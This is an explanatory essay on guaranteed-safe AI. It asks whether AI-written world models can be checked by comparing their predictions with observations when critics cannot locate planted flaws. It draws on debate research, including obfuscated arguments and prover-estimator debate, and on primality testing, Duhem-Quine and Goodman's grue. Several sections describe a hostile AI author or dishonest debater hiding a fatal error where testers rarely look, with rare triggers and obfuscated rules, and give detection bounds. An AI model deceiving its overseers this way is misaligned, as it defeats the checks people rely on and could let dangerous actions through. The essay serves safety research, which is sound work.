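# Testing AI-written world models against observations when critics cannot locate their flaws

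## AI-written world models and the flaws that critics cannot locate

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals in which developers would prove mathematically, before a powerful AI system acts, that its actions stay within agreed limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the framework that these proposals share. The proofs concern a formal model of the world, and for many tasks another AI may have to write that model.

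An AI-written world model could contain a fatal error that no critic can find by reading it. One argument is that critics don't need to find the error, because a wrong model makes wrong predictions. The counterargument is that a hostile author can confine the error to rare and dangerous situations that nobody observes in time. No published source appears to compare these two arguments in this form. Their parts come from separate work on AI debate, guaranteed-safe AI, backdoors (hidden behaviours planted in a program) and the testing of forecasters.

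### Proofs about a model of the world

A guaranteed-safe system has three parts. The world model describes, in mathematics or code, what would happen if the AI took a given action. The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

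Dalrymple and colleagues give the screening of DNA orders as one example. Laboratories order custom sequences from a synthesis company, and an AI system decides which orders to fill. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the verifier tries to prove that the risk of harm stays below a conservative bound, and the company fills only the orders that pass.

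Suppose the model wrongly treats some dangerous structure as harmless. The verifier will find a valid proof that the dangerous sequence is safe, and the company will ship it. The proof is about the model, so it applies to the world only as far as the model is right, and the proof cannot show whether it is. Dropping the world model does not help, because the verifier could then check only how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas harm depends on what the outputs cause.

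According to the paper's calculation, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000 and the plan has 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The developers also need a reason to believe the value of ε, and it has to come from outside the proof.

Much therefore rests on where the world model comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

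| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box: it gives predictions, but nobody can read how it reaches them |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models (models of what causes what, and how often), which people test by whether it gives enough credence to models that humans wrote |
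| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

Engineers already write world models by hand where they know or control the setting, as with aircraft controllers, and scientists do the same for epidemics and particle collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem, which may be too complex to model accurately by hand. One alternative they describe is to have large language models write the model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code with random choices in it, so that running it many times gives a spread of possible outcomes. An advantage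 of code is that people can read it. An AI-written program could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits it.

Some critics object that the world is too complex for any adequate model. One answer from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, but reviewers can still miss an explicit assumption if it sits among tens of thousands of others. The AI that writes the model may also be hostile, meaning that it wants a false model accepted. The framework exists because developers cannot assume that a powerful AI shares their aims, and the same doubt applies to a powerful AI that writes the world model.

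### Debate, and why researchers hoped it would find the errors

If the model is too large for people to check without help, another AI can look for the errors. The best-developed version of this is AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone, and training rewards the winner.

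*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with code review. One AI submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first AI defends the function by tracing through it, and the opponent disputes a single step, a call to an outside library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

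Such a debate examines only one path down a branching tree of claims. Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate at OpenAI, explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. If the opponent picks the path while looking for a flaw, and the path ends in a claim that holds up, the judge has reason to trust the whole tree. But she added the condition that the opponent must raise all the relevant criticisms. A win over an opponent that cannot find the flaw gives the judge very little reason to trust the tree.

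The early theory avoided this difficulty by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument. Under that assumption, the 2018 paper proved that a judge with modest computing power could correctly judge answers to very hard problems, including some whose full arguments are exponentially long. Nobody expected real AI systems to have unlimited computing power, but researchers hoped the systems' learned shortcuts would be good enough to lead a debate to the right answer.

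### The obfuscated arguments problem

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested the method with people. Debaters who knew physics well stood in for the AI systems and argued over physics problems, and paid online workers judged the debates. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which ensured that the debate problems were beyond them.

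At first, dishonest debaters did well by dodging questions or by shifting the meaning of their words halfway through. To stop this, the researchers imposed a fixed structure of claims and objections and introduced a form of cross-examination, in which a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to explain what a statement meant. These changes worked, but Barnes and Christiano had no fix for another tactic. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

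In an obfuscated argument of this kind, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A few bad steps make the argument invalid, but it is too long to search and neither debater knows where those steps are. The honest debater can only reply that each step has some small chance of being wrong. Cross-examination does not help much, because the dishonest debater cannot reveal the location of a flaw without knowing it.

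The dishonest debater starts from the answer it must defend and looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts the sub-claim, asserts that it implies the answer, and then defends both assertions in the same way. After many rounds, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains enough false but plausible assumptions to support almost anything.

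Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where it is possible to count the errors exactly. Let F be a false statement, and let A be a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater claims A, and also claims that A implies F. Exactly one of these is false, but finding out which means finding out whether A is true. Either claim can then be split again. To defend a claim X, the debater picks another even-odds statement B and asserts two things:

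- B implies X.
- If B implies X, then X.

If X is true, both assertions are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and B determines which. Each round of splitting therefore doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. Ten rounds turn a false X into 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true.

Random checking is a poor way to find a rare flaw. If one of 1,000 steps is bad, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it and would have to check 500 for an even chance.

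The judge also cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest arguments are often long too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, one question produced around 30 claims in each tree with less than half of the tree expanded. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who considers an error unlikely enough to trust it, and another who considers an error likely enough to reject it. The steps that the judge checks are all correct in an honest argument and almost all correct in a dishonest one.

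### The RSA-2048 example

An example from cryptography shows the symmetry between the two sides. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit decimal number, the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is composite (that it has factors other than 1 and itself) without finding the factors. A widely used form of encryption depends on how hard those factors are to find.

The question for debate is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs one of the fast tests, which gives the answer yes, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none. The dishonest debater chooses X so that both debaters think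 a factor is about as likely to be below X as above it.

The honest debater knows that at least one half of this argument is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which half, here and at every further split, would have factored the number. So the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and its proof. As the two arguments branch further, each debate ends at a small claim that one debater calls correct and the other says has a slight chance of being wrong. That claim is always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest argument it is wrong only in the very rare case where the debate has landed on the actual factors.

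Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic and do not think it would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look quite different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that proofs about primality tests are much easier to check than claims about factors. Failure to find a mistake would then support the honest proof but lend little support to the other argument. Their physics examples worry them more, because the dishonest arguments there had no such feature to distinguish them from honest ones.

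The evidence for that last point is suggestive but limited. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, someone could build an indistinguishable false argument for every physics question they had studied. They published several such arguments but no success rates. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, the reply was "Not systematically", but it also raised the possibility that AI systems would be better at this tactic than people are.

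### From arguments to world models

Barnes and Christiano wrote about arguments, so applying their finding to world models takes a short inference. In the DNA example, suppose that the world model is a program with thousands of rules about which structures do what in the body. A proof that an order is safe may rely on hundreds of these rules, and one false rule can be enough to invalidate it. An author who followed the recipe would fill the model with assumptions that a careful biologist might also have made, each of which might be true or false, chosen so that together they imply that a dangerous sequence is safe. The author would not need to know which assumption was false. If the author did know and kept quiet, a critic reading the code would see much the same thing.

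Level 3 of the framework, the full audit by experts, is the natural defence. It would work if the experts had the resources to check every rule and could recognise a false one. Resources are already a problem in debate. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone with enough resources to check every step could write out the whole argument and run a checker over it, without needing a debate. For a world model, recognising a false rule may be the harder part. A reader can often tell that a step of logic is invalid by reading it, but the effect of a particular protein on human cells is a fact about biology, and a wrong value for it looks much like a right one.

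They concluded that people should trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. That could be the case if the argument is short, or if it is robust enough to fail only when many of its steps are wrong. A large world model is not short, and later work on debate examined whether it can be robust.

### What better debate rules achieve

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids obfuscation by dropping the branching tree. One debater writes out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge, the other points to a single step, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater can win this game with a realistic amount of computing. However, for the problems where people most want help, the full argument may be far too long to write out.

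A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), proposed keeping the tree and letting the critic test its opponent on a problem the critic has made up. In the factoring case, the critic multiplies two primes it has chosen and shows the product to a fresh copy of its opponent. If the copy claims it can rule out factors here too, the critic reveals the factors to show that the claim is false. This works when the critic can make up problems with known answers that look just like the disputed ones. The post also gives a counterexample, based on a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody can feasibly make up such a problem.

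Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) obtained a more general result in *Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing the critic's task. As before, a prover breaks the main claim into sub-claims. The critic, called the estimator, no longer has to point to a flaw and only gives a probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover then picks one sub-claim and has to say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The process repeats on that sub-claim, and a human judges the final one. If the prover named the direction of the estimator's error correctly, it earns a reward proportional to the size of that error.

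This moves the burden of locating the error from the critic to the author. Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is most likely true, in which case the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing even though the estimator never found the flaw.

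Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the prover's average reward below what an honest prover would get. They also prove that an honest prover can get that higher reward against any estimator if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. In their example of a majority vote among scientific studies, if two-thirds of the studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4.

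The number of debates that prover-estimator debate saves depends on stability. With q sub-claims per round and d rounds, plain recursive debate with a critic choosing at random needs on the order of qᵈ debates to catch one flaw, while prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρᵈ. With ten sub-claims, three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is 1,000 debates compared with 64.

The advantage over random checking disappears when every step of an argument has to hold. If a conclusion depends on all of q sub-claims, errors can be spread so that each sub-claim is wrong only one time in q, but at least one is wrong every time, which makes the conclusion wrong every time too. By definition, ρ then equals q, and the protocol does no better than random checking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot tell true arguments from false ones when both are unstable, and it is built to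 reject both. The method is therefore useful only when arguments are stable, but its safety does not depend on stability.

The guarantee also applies only to average rewards over many questions, so the verdict on any one question may be wrong. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator by other means. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from the preprint's definition of stability. It is still not known how often real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that scientific claims with many noisy sources of evidence may have them, while mathematical proofs may not.

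A safety proof that draws on a world model looks more like the mathematical case. It tends to need many rules to be right together, so an estimator can defeat it by doubting each rule slightly. That would rule out the hostile author's model, but also an honest author's correct one, and the developers would have nothing left to verify their AI against. Better debate rules alone do not solve this problem. However, a world model, unlike an argument about prime factors, implies what people should observe, and a failed prediction counts against the model even if nobody can name the faulty rule.

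## The case for testing: a failed prediction refutes a model without showing where it is wrong

In a pure debate, the judge sees only the steps of an argument. Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and generalising from data, and debate covers the first. One of the dishonest arguments they published defends the answer "It speeds up" to a physics problem. They saw no easy way to find its flaw without checking every step. But anyone who could set up the situation and time the motion would see that the answer was wrong without needing to know why.

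Debate does not use such experiments because it is meant for questions that nobody can settle by observation. A world model is easier to test because many of the events it predicts are harmless and observable. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges for world models that language models write as code.

Programmers already test code whose flaws they cannot locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that a code reviewer finds it hard to spot a bug by reading, but can often guess from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. No single passing test shows that the code works, but many together can make it likely.

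### The argument in premises

Nobody appears to have set the argument out formally for world models, but it needs only five premises:

1. A world model specific enough to support a safety proof also gives probabilities for events that people can safely observe.
2. An error serious enough to make the proof misleading also makes some of those probabilities wrong.
3. Testers can compare the probabilities with what happens, without understanding how the model produces them.
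4. If the error spoils some share p of the observations that testers make, enough independent observations will almost certainly expose it.
5. A proof about a model that predicts wrongly gives no assurance about the world.

Developers can therefore detect and reject a dangerously wrong model without locating its error, however long the model is and however well its author has obfuscated it. Skill at argument does not help the author, because the author does not control how the observations turn out.

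The argument is strongest when testers draw test cases at random from the situations in which the AI will later work. The share p is then also how often the error matters in use, so the AI will seldom meet an error that escapes a long test. A critic would dispute the claim that a dangerous error also shows up in safe observations, because a hostile author would look for errors that are rare and catastrophic.

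### An exact analogy: composite numbers

This argument holds without qualification for the Miller–Rabin test in number theory, which can prove that a number is composite without finding any of its factors.

To test whether an odd number n is prime, we write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd. We choose a smaller number a, called the base, and find the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. We then square that remainder up to s − 1 times, dividing by n and keeping the remainder each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders in the sequence is n − 1. This follows from Fermat's theorem that aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime n, and from the fact that 1 has only two square roots modulo a prime, 1 and −1. If neither condition holds, n is certainly composite, and a is called a *witness* to that.

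With n = 35 and a = 2, n − 1 is 2 × 17, so there is only one remainder to check. 2¹⁷ is 131,072, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 35. If 35 were prime, the remainder would be 1 or 34, so the calculation shows that 35 is composite without finding its factors, 5 and 7.

The same calculation settles the dispute over RSA-2048. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. If all of these claims were true, the number would be prime and no base could be a witness. A single witness therefore proves that at least one of the claims is false, without searching any interval.

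Witnesses are also easy to find. For any composite number, at least three-quarters of the possible bases are witnesses, so the chance that 20 random bases include no witness is below one in a trillion.

World models lack two of the features that make Rabin's algorithm work so well. The algorithm is always correct when the number is prime (Valiant, 2019), so a prime never fails the test, whereas an honestly written world model may. Also, no theorem guarantees that a wrong world model fails on three-quarters of observations, or on any particular share.

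A primality test can be much less reliable when a malicious party chooses the number. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues constructed 2,048-bit composites that OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, declared prime one time in 16 in its default configuration, although the advertised error rate was 2⁻⁸⁰. One in 16 is the worst-case limit for two random bases. A few bases are enough for numbers that arise at random, because most composites have far more witnesses (bases that reveal them as composite) than the minimum, but a hostile author can pick a composite with as few as possible. They also built 1,024-bit composites that always passed the test in another library, GNU GMP, at its recommended minimum number of rounds. Testers of world models should likewise plan for the worst case and choose their observations after the author has fixed the model, in a way the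 author cannot predict.

### How many observations a test needs

Suppose a hidden error makes a model's predictions clearly wrong for 5% of observations. The probability that none of n independent observations contradicts the model is then 0.95ⁿ. For 60 observations this is 4.6%, so the test has about a 95% chance of detecting the error.

The chance of detecting an error this way does not depend on the model's length, whereas random checks of an argument's steps become less likely to find a single flaw as the argument grows. Sixty observations are as likely to expose an error in a model with a million rules as in one with 1,000, provided the error still makes 5% of the predictions wrong. If an error makes a fraction p of predictions wrong, a 95% chance of detecting it takes about 3/p observations, or 300 when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

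The chance of catching an error depends on how independent the observations are. If the 60 observations come in six batches of ten, and an error spoils either a whole batch or none of it, the testers in effect have only six observations and a 26% chance of catching the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues face a similar problem. They show that enough independent evidence for each claim can turn a fragile argument into one their debate protocol can handle, but the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish that by other means.

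Testing can also supply ε, the probability that the model is wrong at any one step, which guaranteed-safe AI needs from outside the proof. If none of 3,000 independent observations clashes with the model, the testers can be 95% confident that clashes occur less than once in 1,000 observations under the same conditions. That is still a weak guarantee for long plans. For a 1,000-step plan to have a 99% chance of staying within the model, ε has to be about one in 100,000, and supporting that figure takes around 300,000 observations without a clash.

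Dalrymple and colleagues give a simpler example in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is far from certain, because a car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention. They also point out that the result may stop holding if, for example, human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

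### How one event can sink a model

Most world models give probabilities, so a single observation rarely contradicts them outright. The usual measure of how strongly an observation counts against a model is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under a rival account divided by its probability under the model.

Suppose the model's probability of a valve sticking is one in a million per use, and the true figure is one in 1,000. If the valve sticks once, that result was 1,000 times more likely under the true figure than under the model's. A developer who had been 99% sure of the model should now think it about ten times more likely to be wrong than right, if these are the only two possibilities.

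Each use in which the valve doesn't stick shifts the odds towards the model by only about 0.1%, so it takes some 6,900 of them to offset one stuck valve. If the valve sticks for the first time on the 1,000th use, the combined evidence is still about 370 to 1 against the model. This asymmetry helps the testers, because a safety proof usually depends on claims that certain events are very rare, and a single event damages those claims most. But the testers still have to wait for the valve to stick. If it sticks once in 1,000 uses on average, they need about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

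The tester has to propose the rival account before the observation is made. Almost any observation is improbable if it is described in enough detail, and a tester who invents the rival afterwards can always find one that would have predicted the result. But the rival can be as simple as "this valve sticks 1,000 times more often than the model predicts", which doesn't require a second model of the whole system.

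### When the author blames the instruments

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and whatever else might interfere, so when it fails, logic alone does not show whether the hypothesis or one of these assumptions is wrong. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. When a world model's prediction fails, its author can therefore always blame something other than the model.

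In a 1980s patent dispute, for example, Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, claimed that his machine put out more energy than it took in. According to the court opinion in *Newman v. Quigg*, the evidence included several reports of tests, at universities and elsewhere, that appeared to show a surplus. It also included an affidavit from a member of the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, who called the result "impossible".

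Under court orders, the National Bureau of Standards (1986) then spent several months measuring the power going in and coming out. Its engineers could compare the two without finding a mistake in Newman's theory. The input was larger under every condition they tested. Leary reported for the Associated Press that Newman called the results biased and meaningless and complained of unconventional instruments and methods.

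Complaints of this kind are sometimes right. When Uranus departed from its predicted path in the 19th century, astronomers kept Newton's laws and blamed an unseen planet, and they found Neptune. When Mercury also departed from its predicted path, some of them blamed another unseen planet, but there was none, and the error was in Newton's laws. In both cases, proposing a planet led to a new prediction that observers could check. Developers can likewise ask an author who wants to rescue a model for a new prediction that can be checked.

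Developers can also ask the author to commit, before the test, to a finished model and its assumptions about sensors and starting conditions. The predictions are about what the instruments will read. A failed prediction then counts against the model and assumptions together. If the safety proof depends on the same assumptions, the developers do not need to know which part failed, because an error in any part, including the sensor assumptions, makes the proof unsound.

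Cross-examination served a similar purpose in debate, because it pressed debaters to settle the details of a statement in advance. When a world model is written in code, testers can run the finished program on any situation, and the author cannot adjust the answer.

Authors can often blame a failed prediction on the starting conditions, because nobody can measure them completely. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, argues that only exact predictions require complete data. A model can instead predict that a temperature, for example, will stay below 50 for every starting condition in a given range. If the temperature goes higher, the author can blame the starting conditions only if they fell outside that range, which is much easier to check.

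Instruments that are used only in the test are a harder case, because the safety proof does not depend on them. Suppose the sensor that detects a stuck valve never misses one but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 uses. Most alarms would then be false if the model were right, and a single alarm says much less about the valve. A second sensor that fails independently of the first restores nearly all of the evidence:

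| Evidence of a stuck valve | Chance per million uses if the model is right | Chance per million uses if the true rate is one in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect sensor reports it | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| One imperfect sensor reports it | 101 | 1,100 | 11 to 1 |
| Two independent imperfect sensors both report it | 1.01 | 1,000 | 990 to 1 |

An author who has to state the false-alarm rate before the test cannot raise it afterwards to explain away a bad result, and the testers can check the stated rate on valves they know are working. Committing in advance does not answer Duhem's point in general, but it leaves the author few excuses, and the testers can check most of them.

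### Honest models fail too

Every world model simplifies and is therefore somewhat wrong, so a strict enough test would reject any of them. Suppose an honestly written model puts the chance of some event at 10% and the true figure is 11%. Nobody will notice the gap in 100 observations. In 100,000 observations, the gap is about ten times the expected random error, and an ordinary statistical test will reject the model.

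The testers therefore need a threshold that allows for harmless error. They can build one from the likelihood ratio. They write down the rival's probabilities before each observation, divide the rival's probability for the actual result by the model's, and multiply these ratios together as the test proceeds. If the model is exactly right, the probability that the running product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the test goes on. The mathematician Jean Ville published this theorem in 1939. The testers can therefore stop whenever they like without raising the risk of a false rejection above that limit.

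Testers can protect a model that is only approximately right by giving it a tolerance. If the model predicts 10%, they might agree to accept a true figure of up to 12% and calculate the ratios as if it had predicted 12%. An honestly written model then gets the same protection when the true figure is 11% as it would if its prediction were exact.

Because of this tolerance, the safety proof also has to hold at 12%. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should include uncertainty about itself and that the verifier should account for it. If the proof works at 10% but not at 12%, the developers need a more accurate model, and rejecting the current one is correct even if its author was honest. It is harder to judge an honestly written model that is accurate where safety depends on it and poor elsewhere. A test that scores all predictions equally would reject a good model of valve failures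 because it was bad at forecasting the weather, so the testers have to decide beforehand which predictions matter. That decision requires some understanding of the model, which testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Models too vague to fail

An author could avoid refutation by predicting very little, but the model would then be useless for proving safety. A model that allows any temperature from 0 to 500 will almost never be wrong, but if the safety specification forbids temperatures above 60, the verifier cannot use that model to prove that the system never exceeds 60. To support a proof, the model has to exclude the harmful outcomes or give them very low probabilities, and observations can contradict those predictions.

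This answer is good but incomplete, because a hostile author can set the limit at exactly 60. The proof still works, but no reading below 60 counts against the model, so only the disaster itself could refute it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow this kind of model, since they do not require a model to predict every property of the world or to make precise predictions. Developers who want to test a model therefore have to ask for predictions that the proof does not need, such as the range of temperatures expected on an ordinary day and how fast the temperature rises under load.

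The biological example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* has more to test. To show that a virus cannot infect people, the developers would model how every protein in the virus interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning a model that includes every outcome that can happen, and may include some that cannot. The model is deliberately cautious, and using it would also block some helpful gene therapies. The overall verdict depends on many claims about pairs of proteins, and a laboratory could test a sample of those claims without making a dangerous virus.

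### What a developer can do with a rejection

A program generating an encryption key can discard a composite candidate number and try another without knowing the number's factors. Developers can treat a rejected world model the same way if they can easily produce new ones. Until they have a replacement, they can refuse any proof that relies on the rejected model and keep the AI switched off or under a more cautious policy.

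A large world model may be too expensive to throw away when a prediction fails. The failure narrows the search for the error, though it does not show how to repair the model. Critics who previously had to search the whole model can now trace the calculation that produced the wrong answer. If the model has 10,000 rules and only 300 of them played a part in that prediction, any error in the model that caused the failure must involve those 300 or something they left out. Where testers can also measure intermediate quantities, they can check the one halfway through the calculation, see which half contains the first discrepancy, and repeat. For a simple chain of 300 rules, this takes about nine measurements. Critics cannot search an obfuscated argument this way, because nobody can measure whether its intermediate claims are true.

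If critics still cannot find the fault, the developers can widen the model's uncertainty around the failed prediction or stop using the model in similar situations. Both options reduce what the AI can do and assume that the error affects only those situations.

Repairs by the original author are risky. A hostile author could correct the one prediction that failed and leave the underlying error in place, so the repaired model must be tested on a completely new set of observations. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a flawed model will pass. A model that mispredicts 5% of observations has a 4.6% chance of passing a 60-observation test. An author who can submit 15 such models, each facing a fresh test, has about an even chance of getting at least one accepted. The testers can compensate with longer tests, but each rejection also gives the author information about which situations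 they tend to check.

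## The case against: a hostile author can put the error where observations do not reach

Every test described so far depends on the share of predictions that an error makes wrong. If that share is 5%, checking 60 observations will usually expose the error. But a hostile author chooses where the error goes and can make the share much smaller. In the DNA example, the author could write a model that correctly describes thousands of ordinary sequences but treats one dangerous family that nobody has ever made as harmless. A laboratory that tested a sample of the model's claims would find them all correct.

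An error of this kind is a *confined error*, and the situation in which it takes effect is its *trigger*. In its strongest form, the reply to the case for testing has six premises:

1. A world model can match reality in nearly every situation and be wrong in a small set of them.
2. The safety proof relies on the model's predictions in that set, so the error can make a disastrous action provably safe in the model.
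3. The author can choose the set so that testers will seldom or never observe a situation in it.
4. Critics cannot find the error by reading the model, because the author has obfuscated it.
5. Observations outside the set come out the same whether or not the model contains the error, so they are no evidence against it.
6. The AI will meet a situation in the set once people rely on the model.

If all six are true, a fatally wrong model will probably pass its tests, and the verifier will issue valid proofs from it until the AI reaches the trigger. According to this reply, a failed prediction does refute a model, but a dangerous error doesn't have to cause a failed prediction in time.

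The premise about obfuscation has to cover more here than it did in debate, because the author has to disguise both the false rule and the condition under which it applies. A false rule is hard to spot among thousands of plausible ones, but a rule that applies to only one family of sequences might look odd enough to attract a critic's attention. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that someone could plant in an AI model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

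### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past observations alone cannot settle what a model should predict about unobserved cases. His example uses an invented word, "grue". *The New Riddle of Induction* (Chart, 1997) defines a thing as grue if it is green and was first observed before 1 January 2000, or if it is blue and was first observed on or after that date.

Before 2000, every emerald anyone had seen was both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fitted the record equally well. But they implied different colours for emeralds found after that date. Emeralds found since then have been green, which refutes that version of the grue hypothesis. A version with the date set to 2100 still fits every emerald found so far.

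Chart notes that some writers define grue as "green before 2000, blue afterwards", and that some solutions to the puzzle work only for that definition. Under the original definition, no emerald has to change colour. An emerald already in a museum stays green, so looking at it again after the date would not help. Likewise, testers of a world model will not find an error by repeating familiar observations if the error concerns a kind of situation that has not come up yet.

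Nobody believes that emeralds are grue, and the puzzle is to say why not. Cohnitz and Rossberg (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say the lesson is that we need to separate *projectible* predicates, which support predictions about new cases, from those that don't. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers three possible faults in "grue": it refers to a time, it needs a definition in terms of other words, or it picks out an unnatural property. Goodman replied that "green" would have the first two faults for anyone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen".

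In practice people handle grue-like hypotheses well enough, because they can read a hypothesis and reject it if it is strange. A reader who found the rule "harmless, unless first made after the launch date" in a world model would reject the model. If the model is obfuscated, testers cannot see such a rule. They have only the model's record of correct predictions, which a grue-like model shares with a sound one.

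### The limit on passive testing

The record does become informative if an observation lands in the set of situations where the model is wrong. Suppose the testers are passive, meaning that they record situations as they arise and do not pick them. The probability b that a single observation lands in the set then depends on how often those situations arise.

To see what any test can achieve, compare two worlds. In one, the model is exactly right. The other is the real world, which differs from the model only inside the set. Let the same N situations come up in both worlds, with the same luck outside the set. If none of the N situations falls in the set, the two worlds produce identical records, and every possible test must return the same verdict on both. The verdicts can differ only if at least one observation lands in the set. For independent observations, the probability of that is

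1 − (1 − b)ᴺ, which is at most Nb.

The probability of rejecting the flawed model is therefore at most this much higher than the probability of rejecting a correct one. Cryptographers call the difference between the two probabilities the test's *advantage*. The simpler limit, Nb, holds even when the observations depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

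If b is one in a million, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of 100,000 observations falls in the set. Testers who set their threshold so that a correct model fails 1% of the time will therefore reject the flawed one at most 10.5% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one observation in the set takes about three million observations. If people then use the model 100 million times under the same conditions, about 100 of those uses will fall in the set.

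| How often the set comes up | Chance that 100,000 observations reach it | Observations needed for a 95% chance | Expected encounters in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 30 million | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 300 million | 1 |

More computing power or better statistics cannot overcome this limit. Keeping the test situations secret cannot either, because the derivation already assumes that the author doesn't know which situations will come up. Testers may also do worse than the limit, which counts every visit to the set as a detection. If the model is only somewhat wrong about the probabilities inside the set, a single visit may be weak evidence of the error.

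The ratio of uses to tests matters most. An author who wants a 95% chance that the set comes up at least once in U uses needs b, the chance that it comes up in any one use, to be about 3/U. The chance that N observations catch the error is then about 3N/U, as long as N is much smaller than U. With 100,000 observations and 100 million uses, it is 0.3%. If the testers could make as many observations as there will later be uses, the author could not avoid detection this way, because a set likely to come up in use would be just as likely to come up in the test.

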